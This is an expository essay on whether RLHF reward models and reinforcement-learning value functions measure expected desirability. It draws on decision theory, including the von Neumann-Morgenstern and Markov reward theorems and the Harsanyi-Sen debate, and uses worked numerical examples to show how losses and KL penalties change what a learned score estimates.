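# Whether learned rewards and values measure the expected desirability of outcomes

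## What it means for a score to be an expected desirability

Many AI systems contain, or depend on during training, a component that rates a situation, an action or a piece of text with a single number. Engineers use these numbers to pick moves, choose between draft answers and steer further training. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, rates an option by its expected desirability, which is the average of how good its possible results are, each weighted by its probability. On the orthodox view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability.

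A learned score of 0.7 sometimes estimates how well things will go on average. At other times it measures something else, such as how often raters would pick one answer over another, and using it to weigh risks will lead to mistakes. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because they look alike and share terms such as "value", "reward" and "preference".

### Scores in trained systems

One such number comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point on. Designers often discount later rewards, so that with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a trained network. A value function gives the expected return from each state if the system follows a given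 policy from then on.

A program that plays noughts and crosses might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Its return from any position is then either 1 or 0, so its expected return is its chance of winning. A position from which it wins seven games in ten has a value of 0.7, even though the reward for reaching that position is 0.

Writing a letter of apology has no predefined reward, so developers learn one from people's choices. A chatbot user may see two drafts and click on the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. The score then serves as the reward when they train the chatbot further, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One draft might score 2.3 and the other 0.8. Scores of 102.3 and 100.8 would work just as well, because only differences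 matter under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption linking scores to choices, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the typical set-up Lambert describes, one reward covers the whole answer and developers do not discount it.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. Lambert notes that the labels used to train such models show whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the solver is on the right path. For example, in solving 3x + 5 = 20, the step "3x = 15" earns a high score. The step "3x + 5 = 4 × 5" might too, because it is correct, even though it doesn't help find x.

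### Why a ranking is not enough

An outcome is what actually comes about. For the letter of apology it might be that the friend forgives, or that she does not; the letter itself is only what a rater sees. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and in this sense nearly every real choice is a choice between lotteries. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

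EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

If a person can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and her comparisons never form a cycle, then she can be assigned utilities that reproduce her ranking. Any other numbers in the same order reproduce it equally well, but they can rank gambles differently by expected utility, because that ranking also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers.

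How someone ranks outcomes isn't enough to predict which gambles they will take. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank three outcomes as bad, middling and good. Ann's utilities for them are 0, 5 and 10, and Ben's are 0, 9 and 10. Each can choose either the middling outcome for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of the bad one. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for both of them. Ann takes the gamble because the middling outcome is worth only 5 to her, while Ben chooses the middling outcome because it is worth 9 to him.

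The same problem arises whenever someone averages scores, even when no gamble is involved, because an average is informative only if the gaps between the scores are informative. If one chatbot's two answers score 2 and 4 and another's score 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first chatbot has the higher average. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 leaves every answer's rank unchanged, but the second chatbot's average rises to 5, and it now has the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers to show that expectations of merely ordinal utilities are meaningless.

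### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using choices between gambles to give meaning to the gaps between outcomes on a person's scale. The person chooses between getting the middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields either the good outcome or the bad one. We vary the chance of the good outcome until the person is indifferent between the two options. Ann is indifferent at 50% and Ben at 90%, so the middling outcome lies halfway up Ann's scale and nine tenths of the way up Ben's.

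The procedure assumes that people rate gambles by their expected utility, which is the claim that needs support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported it by starting from preferences alone and listing four conditions on them, called axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates several of these axioms with fruit and chocolate.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana counts as indifference, but having no view on how justice compares with mercy violates completeness.

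A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C. This rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to C, B to A and C to B. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with these preferences would pay a little to swap C for A, then trade A for B and B for C, and end up with C again but less money.

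Under the independence axiom, a preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin toss that gives her an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a toss of the same coin that gives her a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This must hold however the coin is weighted, because the chocolate is equally likely in both lotteries.

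If Ben likes chocolate best, a banana next and an apple least, continuity implies that he is indifferent between a banana and a coin toss for chocolate or an apple, given some weighting of the coin. Some people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, convincingly, that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill, though crossing carries a small risk of death.

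The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents those preferences. A utility function represents a person's preferences when the person likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The proof also assumes that every mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery, and that a lottery over lotteries reduces to a simple one by the ordinary rules of probability. The theorem applies even to people who never calculate an expected utility, as long as their choices fit this pattern.

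The theorem fixes the utility function only up to its zero point and its unit. If u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. If we double Ann's utilities and add 1, they become 1, 11 and 21; the gamble is now worth 13 against 11, and she still takes it. No such rescaling turns Ann's numbers into Ben's. So a utility of 7 means nothing by itself, and neither does "twice as good", but "the step from bad to middling is nine times the step from middling to good" is a meaningful claim about Ben. The theorem also provides no way to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's, which matters when pooling many raters' judgements into one score.

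Many people make choices that violate the axioms. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is set to 0, the first choice implies that 0.34·u(2,400) is greater than 0.33·u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. Decision theorists still disagree on whether this shows a fault in the people or in the independence axiom.

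The gap between theorem and practice is even wider in preference data for chatbots. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert observes that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number, but that the theorem's conditions essentially fail there. Raters' preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes cyclic, and compress many dimensions into one. Some of these complaints are more serious than others. Cycles violate transitivity, which is one of the axioms. Changes over time and framing effects mean that there may be no single stable set of preferences for the axioms to apply to. But a person who cares about tone, length and honesty can satisfy every axiom if she trades them off consistently.

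A designer can also set the utilities directly instead of inferring them from raters' choices. For example, the designer can assign 1 to a win and 0 to anything else, then train a network to estimate the average. The network's score is then an expected utility by construction, to the extent that the estimate is good. If the designer wants rewards that are given at each step and add up, the preferences behind them must satisfy a further axiom.

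### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a definition in 1965 that suits learned values rather well. He assigned desirability to propositions, such as "it rains" or "Ann sends the letter", and treated acts as propositions that a person can make true. Divide a proposition p into mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true. Then

Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂)·P(p₂ | p) + …

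where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. If Ann sends the letter, her friend forgives her with probability 0.7 (desirability 10) or ignores her with probability 0.3 (desirability 0), so sending it has a desirability of 7. Forgiveness can itself be warm or cool. Say it is warm six times in ten, with a desirability of 12, and otherwise cool, with a desirability of 7. The average of those is again 10, and the letter keeps its 7.

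Jeffrey's theory therefore needs no separate category of final outcomes with a different kind of desirability. Anything on the right-hand side may itself be an uncertain prospect. A position halfway through a game is one example, and its value is an average over the positions that may follow. Leonard Savage's older theory separates the utilities of outcomes from the expected utilities of acts, and it works properly only if the act has no influence on which state of the world obtains. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot easily describe her choice that way, because quitting changes how long she is likely to live. Jeffrey's probabilities are conditional on the act, so they account for this influence. The probabilities in a value function are likewise conditional on the present state and the policy followed from then on.

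### Four questions for a trained score

Whether a trained number can be read as an expected desirability depends first on what is being scored. It may be an outcome, or only a record that an evaluator saw. Even a score of outcomes may treat as equal some outcomes that a person values differently. The noughts-and-crosses program above, for example, scores a draw the same as a loss. Suppose one move leads to a win or a loss with equal chances, while another leads to a win 40% of the time and a draw otherwise. The program's values for these moves are 0.5 and 0.4, so it picks the first, riskier move. For a player to whom a draw is worth half a win, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7, so the second move is better.

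Differences in a probability of success have a meaning suited to gambles if success and failure are all that matter. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected utility is the probability of success. It is an open question whether differences in a score that a network learned from comparisons of finished answers also have such a meaning. They get their meaning from how raters choose between two answers, and Ann and Ben would make the same choice between any two of their three outcomes.

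The formalism does not specify whose probabilities, or which kind, should weight the average. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the probabilities in an expected utility may be a person's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. For a value function, the choice of policy matters as much, since a position worth 0.7 when a beginner plays it may be worth 0.95 when an expert does. A score that averages correctly over its training cases may also not apply to new ones, just as a mountaineer with excellent weather statistics for a region must still judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. Nor do preferences always determine which probabilities to use. In Jeffrey's theory, two probability functions can fit the same coherent preferences and yet disagree about which of two events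 is more likely.

One standard for a score's accuracy is calibration, which means that for each prediction, the average result among the cases that receive it equals that prediction. For example, a calibrated game-playing program wins 70% of the positions it rates at 0.7. Calibration depends on the cases considered, so a program calibrated against weak opponents may be badly miscalibrated against strong ones. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If a program wins half its games and rates every position at 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

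The opposite failing is harder to notice. Suppose a program always outputs the square of its true chance of winning. It ranks all positions correctly, and it plays as well as a program with perfect estimates as long as each move leads to one known position. But it can choose wrongly when a move's result is uncertain. Suppose one move certainly leads to a position with a 0.55 chance of winning, and another is equally likely to lead to a position with a 0.9 chance or one with a 0.1 chance. The true averages are 0.55 and 0.5, but the program averages the squares, gets about 0.30 and 0.41, and picks the worse move.

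## When a sum of rewards can represent preferences over uncertain outcomes

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assigns a single number, its utility, to each outcome as a whole. A reinforcement learner receives a reward at every step, and its value function estimates the expected sum of these rewards. That estimate is an expected utility only if the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that it always is. According to his reward hypothesis, we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

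Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for. In their framework, an outcome is a history, the full sequence of what someone observes and does. A goal is a set of preferences among lotteries over histories. If those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, every history h has a utility u(h).

We can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. If the utility of Ann's day off is 4 before lunch and 7 after it, the reward for lunch is 3, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole day. But the reward for lunch may depend on everything Ann has done since she woke up, so calculating it can require the entire history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom.

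### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single step and t·h for the history that starts with t and continues with h. In the simplest case, the axiom concerns two equally likely histories, one of which will start late because the step t comes first. The person must be indifferent about which one that is:

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁

Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann spends the day at the seaside or at the dentist. Before the toss, she must choose which of the two will begin with an hour's wait at a bus stop. She much prefers the seaside, but under the axiom she doesn't mind which one includes the wait, since she has a 50% chance of waiting either way. If she would dread the dentist while waiting but enjoy looking forward to the seaside, she does mind, and her preferences violate this version of the axiom.

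The general version lets a step reduce the importance of what follows. Each step t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the gap between their utilities by that factor:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B))

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and we can call its utility the reward r(t). The equation becomes

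u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum. For example, three steps with rewards of 3, 2 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.5 at each step have a total utility of 3 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 × 4) = 5. In their Markov reward theorem, Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward and discount factor of this kind represent them. The discount factor is therefore part of the preferences, so a designer who changes it to 0.99 to make training run more smoothly also changes the goal.

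We can also change a Markov reward in fewer ways than an ordinary utility if we want it to represent the same preferences. We can multiply all the rewards by a positive number, but we can't add a constant to each, because that changes how long histories compare with short ones. If the noughts-and-crosses program received an extra point for every move, it would gain by dragging out its games.

### Preferences that violate the axiom

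Suppose a patient rates each day of treatment out of 10 and ranks lotteries over treatments by the expected rating of the worst day. Her preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, since she maximises the expectation of a number attached to each history. If a day rated 5 is added before two treatments whose worst days rate 8 and 3, the worst days become 5 and 3. The gap shrinks from 5 to 2, so the factor for that day must be 0.4. But if the worst days rate 8 and 6, both become 5. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0, so the factor for the same day must be 0. No single factor fits both cases, so no Markov reward represents her preferences.

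Including the worst rating so far in the state description solves this problem. Each new low can then receive a negative reward equal to the drop. If the worst rating starts at 10, days rated 5, 8 and 3 receive rewards of −5, 0 and −2. These add up to −7, which is the worst rating, 3, minus 10. The expected return is again an expected utility, apart from a constant.

Preferences that depend on the spread of returns cause a more serious problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose each policy's score is its average total minus four times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. This better policy requires remembering the first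 reward. But for any Markov reward, some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as every other policy, so no Markov reward can rank the policies as these scores do.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and note that adding the first reward to the state overcomes it. That makes the better policy learnable in this game, but the variance penalty also violates independence. It ranks a guaranteed 2 above a guaranteed 1, but a coin toss between 1 and 2 below a guaranteed 1. No utility function can produce both rankings, however much the state records. Risk aversion can also be consistent. For example, someone who maximises the expected square root of the total dislikes risk, but her preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, and adding the running total to the state is enough to express them as rewards.

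In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways a designer might specify the behaviour they want: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward based on the robot's position and its latest move makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. This is because the fifth axiom lets a first step shrink the gap between two continuations but not reverse it, and the designer prefers left to up after a step left, but up to left after a step up.

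Abel and colleagues also tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked each set with an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. These shares are a poor guide to how often a real designer will run into the problem, because random sets of policies don't resemble the goals people have. A more practical result is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may be unable to write one.

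A plain sum of rewards may not represent someone's preferences, even if what has already happened never changes which of two futures they prefer. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call such preferences memoryless in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and prove that representing them requires two numbers per step, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. Suppose falling ill has a reward of −2 and halves a traveller's enjoyment of the rest of his trip. A museum visit that would have been worth 6 now adds 3, so the illness and the visit are together worth 1, whereas adding their separate rewards would give 4.

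A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. It implies that we can plan each part of a history separately, ignoring the parts already fixed. Bowling and colleagues showed that additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom with every factor equal to 1. The traveller's designer could also record the illness in the state and lower the reward for museum visits while it lasts. For all these preferences except the variance penalty, the practical question is whether the state contains enough of the past.

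### Goods that resist comparison

A record of the past doesn't help if the preferences were already incomplete. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that a reward function forces a designer to compare everything with everything else. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They suggest that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may likewise have no common measure.

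Having to choose between the walk and the breakfast doesn't always reveal a preference. A person with no view may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and keep doing so even if we add a small bonus to one of them. Someone who was indifferent would take the bonus every time. The objection therefore seems right about the reward hypothesis, since some goals leave comparisons open and a reward can't. But it doesn't rule out that a trained value is an expected utility. If a designer with no view assigns 3 to the walk and 2 to the breakfast, the value function still averages a utility, but that utility includes a judgement the designer never made.

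Designers sometimes avoid such trade-offs by setting a limit. They might ask for the fastest taxi service that uses at most 5 units of energy per trip on average. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate independence. Suppose route A uses 5 units and saves 4 minutes, while route B uses 8 units and saves 10 minutes. A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the taxi has an equal chance of taking route C instead, which uses 2 units and saves no time. Mixing A with C uses 3.5 units and saves 2 minutes on average. Mixing B with C uses 5 units and saves 5 minutes on average, so it meets the limit and is better than the mixture with A. No single reward for time and energy reproduces both rankings.

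### Whose preferences the reward represents

The preferences in these theorems may belong to the learning system or to the person who designs it. Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for an agent whose own observations determine the reward, then extend it to a designer who holds the preferences and sends the reward to a separate agent. In the second case, the histories are sequences of observations made by the designer, who may observe more than the agent does. For example, a delivery robot's camera might show a parcel on the doorstep, while its designer also hears from the customer that the contents were broken. If the reward reflects such complaints, the robot's value function estimates the designer's expected utility as accurately as the robot's information allows.

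The theorem proves that a suitable reward exists for a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but not that the designer has found it. Abel and colleagues distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the signal that conveys it to the learner, and note that rewards often also serve as "bread crumbs" that speed up learning. Such rewards can change what a value means without changing the best behaviour.

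Suppose the designers of the noughts-and-crosses program rate how promising each position looks, giving every finished game a 0, and reward each move with the change in rating as well as the usual 1 for a win. From a position rated 0.3, the remaining extra rewards add up to −0.3 however the game goes. If the program has a 0.7 chance of winning from there, the position's value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The program still finds the best move, because the same 0.3 is deducted for every available move, but the position's value is not the program's chance of winning.

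### Whether utility measures how good an outcome is

Even a utility that represents someone's preferences perfectly may not measure how good the outcomes are. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly in connection with the work of the economist John Harsanyi. His 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* opens with the failure of the older idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities that we can measure and compare by intuition. Harsanyi thought choices under risk could provide a better basis for the sum.

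Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out Harsanyi's two theorems. The first assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and the ranking of lotteries by overall goodness all satisfy the classical axioms. It also assumes that one lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. With suitable units, the overall ranking then matches the ranking by the sum of everyone's expected utilities. The second theorem reaches a similar sum by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. Harsanyi identified a person's utility with their well-being, and concluded that the theorems support utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of individual well-being.

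The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark rejected that identification. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote, Sen called the second result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write a ranking as a sum but leaves open what the numbers measure. Ben's utilities for the bad, middling and good outcomes, for example, are 0, 9 and 10. The middling outcome may really be nine tenths as good for him as the good one, or it may be only half as good, so that his well-being runs 0, 5, 10, and he is very cautious. He makes the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from his choices which is true.

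Sen and Weymark also object on technical grounds. They regard von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, whereas utilitarianism needs meaningful differences between them (Weymark 2005, *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*). If we cube the expected utility of every lottery, the ranking stays the same. Ann's gamble, worth 6 against 5, becomes worth 216 against 125, and she still takes it. A lottery's cubed value is generally not the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' cubed values, but Sen and Weymark don't consider that a reason to think the original numbers measure well-being.

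In *Weighing goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome applies methods that economists developed for preferences to good, which may or may not depend on what a person prefers. He complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for a representation of her preferences, and so tend to assume that whatever she prefers is better for her. *The Coherence of Good*, a chapter of the 1991 book, argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. If so, some utility function represents how good uncertain prospects are, whatever anyone prefers.

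Differences in this utility still may not measure differences in goodness. They do if the best prospect is always the one with the greatest expected good, a claim that Broome (1992) calls Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*. Broome looks for support for the hypothesis outside risk, in how good adds up across people and across time.

Suppose Ben's outcomes are days whose true goodness is 0, 5 or 10, and that goodness adds up over time, so two middling days are exactly as good as one good day. If his preferences also satisfy the additivity axiom, his utilities must add up too, which makes two middling days worth 18 to him and one good day worth 10. He would then strongly prefer the two middling days, even though the two histories are equally good. So if his preferences follow what is good for him, either his utilities are proportional to goodness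 or they don't add up over time. Someone who accepts that good adds up over time therefore has more reason to think that a utility measures goodness if it splits into a plain sum of rewards than if it is inferred from gambles alone. A critic in the spirit of Sen and Weymark can still ask how we know that two middling days are as good as one good day, if not from what people would choose.

Weymark later granted that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't think it gave Harsanyi the normative support he needed. Greaves thinks the dispute is about words. On her account, the early utilitarians had not settled on any one scale for well-being, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. She thinks he gave the vague term "well-being" a precise meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism,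 in that sense, was true.

She may well be right about the word, but people still have to decide how to use the numbers. As long as Ben's score is used only to choose gambles for Ben, both accounts of his well-being lead to the same choices. Now suppose a system can raise either Ann or Ben from the bad outcome to the middling one. Ann's utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and suppose we have established that the ends of the two scales match. If utilities measure well-being, helping Ben does more good, because he gains 9 and Ann would gain 5. If Ben is merely cautious, helping either one does equal good, and the system would be favouring Ben because he dislikes risk.

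## Which statistic a value function learns

Even if a designer chooses the right rewards, a network may not learn to estimate their expected sum. That depends on the error that training reduces, the training targets and the source of the data. Changing any of these may lead the network to learn something closer to a maximum, a median or a deliberate underestimate, which engineers often still call a value.

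### The Bellman equation

A player's prospects now are an average of her prospects after the next move. For a system that follows a fixed policy, the Bellman equation makes this precise:

V(s) = E[r + γ·V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of the present state s, r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation E averages over the policy's random choices and chance events. Apart from the reward and the discount, this equation is Jeffrey's formula, with the possible next states as the ways the present state could turn out.

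Suppose a program plays a card game with an opening, a middle game and an endgame. Under its current policy, the opening always leads to the middle game. The middle game leads to the endgame with probability 0.8 and to immediate defeat otherwise, and the program wins half of its endgames. A win earns 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. The endgame is therefore worth 0.5, the middle game 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and the opening also 0.4.

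This calculation requires the probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't have. A Monte Carlo estimate doesn't need them, because the program plays many games and averages the returns that followed each state. Suppose it plays five games, loses one in the middle game, and wins two of the four endgames it reaches. The averages are 2/5 = 0.4 for the opening and the middle game and 2/4 = 0.5 for the endgame. I chose these results to match the calculated values exactly, but an estimate for the opening from five games would typically be off by about 0.2.

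Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end of the game. After every step, it moves the value of the state just left towards the reward received plus the current estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all three values start at 0 and η is 0.5. In the first game, the program reaches the endgame and wins. The endgame's value rises to 0.5, while the values of the opening and the middle game stay at 0 because the states after them are still rated 0. In the second game, the program reaches the endgame and loses. The middle game's value moves halfway to 0.5, which makes it 0.25, and the endgame's value falls to 0.25. In the third game, the program loses in the middle game, whose value moves halfway to 0 and becomes 0.125. The opening's value moves halfway to the middle game's previous value of 0.25,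 so it also becomes 0.125 and only now reflects the win in the first game.

Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods can give different values from the same data. Suppose the program plays one full game, which it loses in the endgame, and then practises nine endgames and wins six. The Monte Carlo estimate for the opening is 0, since the only game that began there was lost. Repeating temporal-difference updates on these ten games until the values settle gives 0.6 for the endgame (six wins in ten), and the same value for the middle game and the opening. The temporal-difference estimate uses more of the evidence, but it assumes that the chances in an endgame don't depend on how the program got there. If opponents who survive to the endgame are stronger than the practice opponents, and the state doesn't record this, 0.6 is too high for the opening.

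Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a family of methods between these two. They add up several real rewards and then use an estimate for the rest, which reduces the dependence on early, inaccurate values but increases random variation.

### Why squared error gives the mean

Suppose a network must output one number m for a state whose return X varies. The average squared error is E[(X − m)²]. Its slope with respect to m is 2(m − E[X]), which is zero only when m equals the mean. If the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is 0.1 × (10 − m)² + 0.9 × m², which is 10 at m = 0, 9 at m = 1 and 10 at m = 2. The error is smallest at the mean, 1, even though the return is never 1.

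Squared error also fits the mean when the target is itself partly an estimate. Many systems learn an action value Q(s, a), the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, note that squared error fits Q to the mean of the temporal-difference targets if the network has unlimited capacity and there is no sampling error. If every state's value is the mean of its targets, the values satisfy the Bellman equation.

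When results are either 0 or 1, the usual loss for classifiers shares this property with squared error. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, and it is lowest on average when the predictor gives the true probability of success. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes training a predictor of a language model's success rate with this loss.

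Training with a loss that targets the mean can still produce the wrong mean. The data must come from the policy being evaluated, because a value function trained on a beginner's games learns the beginner's chances of winning. Q-learning, a widely used variant, can learn the value of the best policy from someone else's games because its target uses the highest-rated next action instead of the one actually taken. It still averages over chance events, but it takes the maximum over actions.

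Murphy explains that Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action converges to the optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. If the learning rate stays at 0.5, the latest target always makes up half of the estimate, so the values never converge.

A network uses the same parameters to compute every state's value, instead of storing a separate value for each state. If it can't distinguish two positions worth 0.9 and 0.1, it gives both their average over the training data, which is 0.5 if they are equally common and 0.74 if the first is four times as common. That average is calibrated on the training data but wrong for both positions.

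With temporal-difference learning, shared parameters can also keep the values from converging. Suppose a network with a single parameter w assigns one state the value w and the next state 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0 and w should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8w. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, a learning rate of 0.1 takes w from 1 to 1.08, then 1.17, and so on without limit. A policy that visits the first state would also continue from the second state to the end. Each update on that step multiplies w by 0.6, so if the data include both steps equally often, w shrinks to 0. With more complicated networks, values may diverge even on data from the policy being evaluated. Monte Carlo targets don't have this problem because they contain no estimates.

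### Losses that target something else

The example return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If training minimizes the average absolute error instead of the squared error, the best guess is the median, which is 0. A system that chooses by medians would therefore take a certain 0.5 over this gamble, however large the prize.

An expectile is the estimate m that minimizes expected squared error when returns above and below m can have different weights. With equal weights, it is the mean. For the 0.9 expectile, errors have weight 0.9 when the return is above m and 0.1 when it is below. If the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the weighted errors on the two sides balance when 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − m) = 0.9 × 0.1 × m, which gives m = 5.

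Suppose the alternative is a certain return of 2. This is better than the gamble if we compare by the mean, which is 1 for the gamble, but worse if we compare by the 0.9 expectile, which is 5. Both numbers come from networks trained on the same returns, and we can't tell from a score of 5 that the average return is 1.

### Values under a KL penalty

Developers who train a chatbot with RLHF usually penalise it for drifting from a reference policy, often the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the new policy produces, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy produce y. An answer that the new policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears.

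Suppose that, for some question, the reference policy writes an answer scored 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise an answer scored 0. What these scores measure is a separate matter. The highest average score a policy can reach, after subtracting the penalty, is

V* = β·log E[exp(r/β)]

where r is the score and the expectation is over the reference policy's answers. For this question V* is about 7.7 when β is 1 and about 1.6 when β is 10.

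The formula gives the average score under a new policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The new policy is the one that makes this difference largest. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is 10, the good answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23. The average score is then 2.3 and the penalty is 0.7, which leaves 1.6. When β is 1, the new policy writes the good answer almost every time, so the average score is about 10 and the penalty is 2.3, which leaves 7.7. That value differs from both the new policy's average score and the reference policy's, which is 1.

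Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this quantity in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* to train language models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each problem, they sample eight answers from the reference policy, put the rewards into the formula with β set to 1/2, and subtract the result from the reward during training. For a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten, the exact value is 0.25. But they train the policy with β set to 0.001, for which the optimal value of the same problem is 0.998. The number they subtract therefore estimates neither the success rate nor the optimal value under the penalty they train with. It would be a poor forecast of whether the model will solve the problem, but it works well as a baseline, since the models become about as accurate as those trained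 with standard methods, in as little as half the time.

Estimates from a few samples also tend to be too low. In the chatbot example with β equal to 1, a sample of eight answers contains no good one 43% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The average estimate is about 4.7, but the true value is 7.7. Brantley and colleagues show that this bias shrinks quickly with more samples, provided the chance of a correct answer is not too close to 0. Some developers avoid the problem by using the average reward instead, which in this example is 1. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses this substitution.

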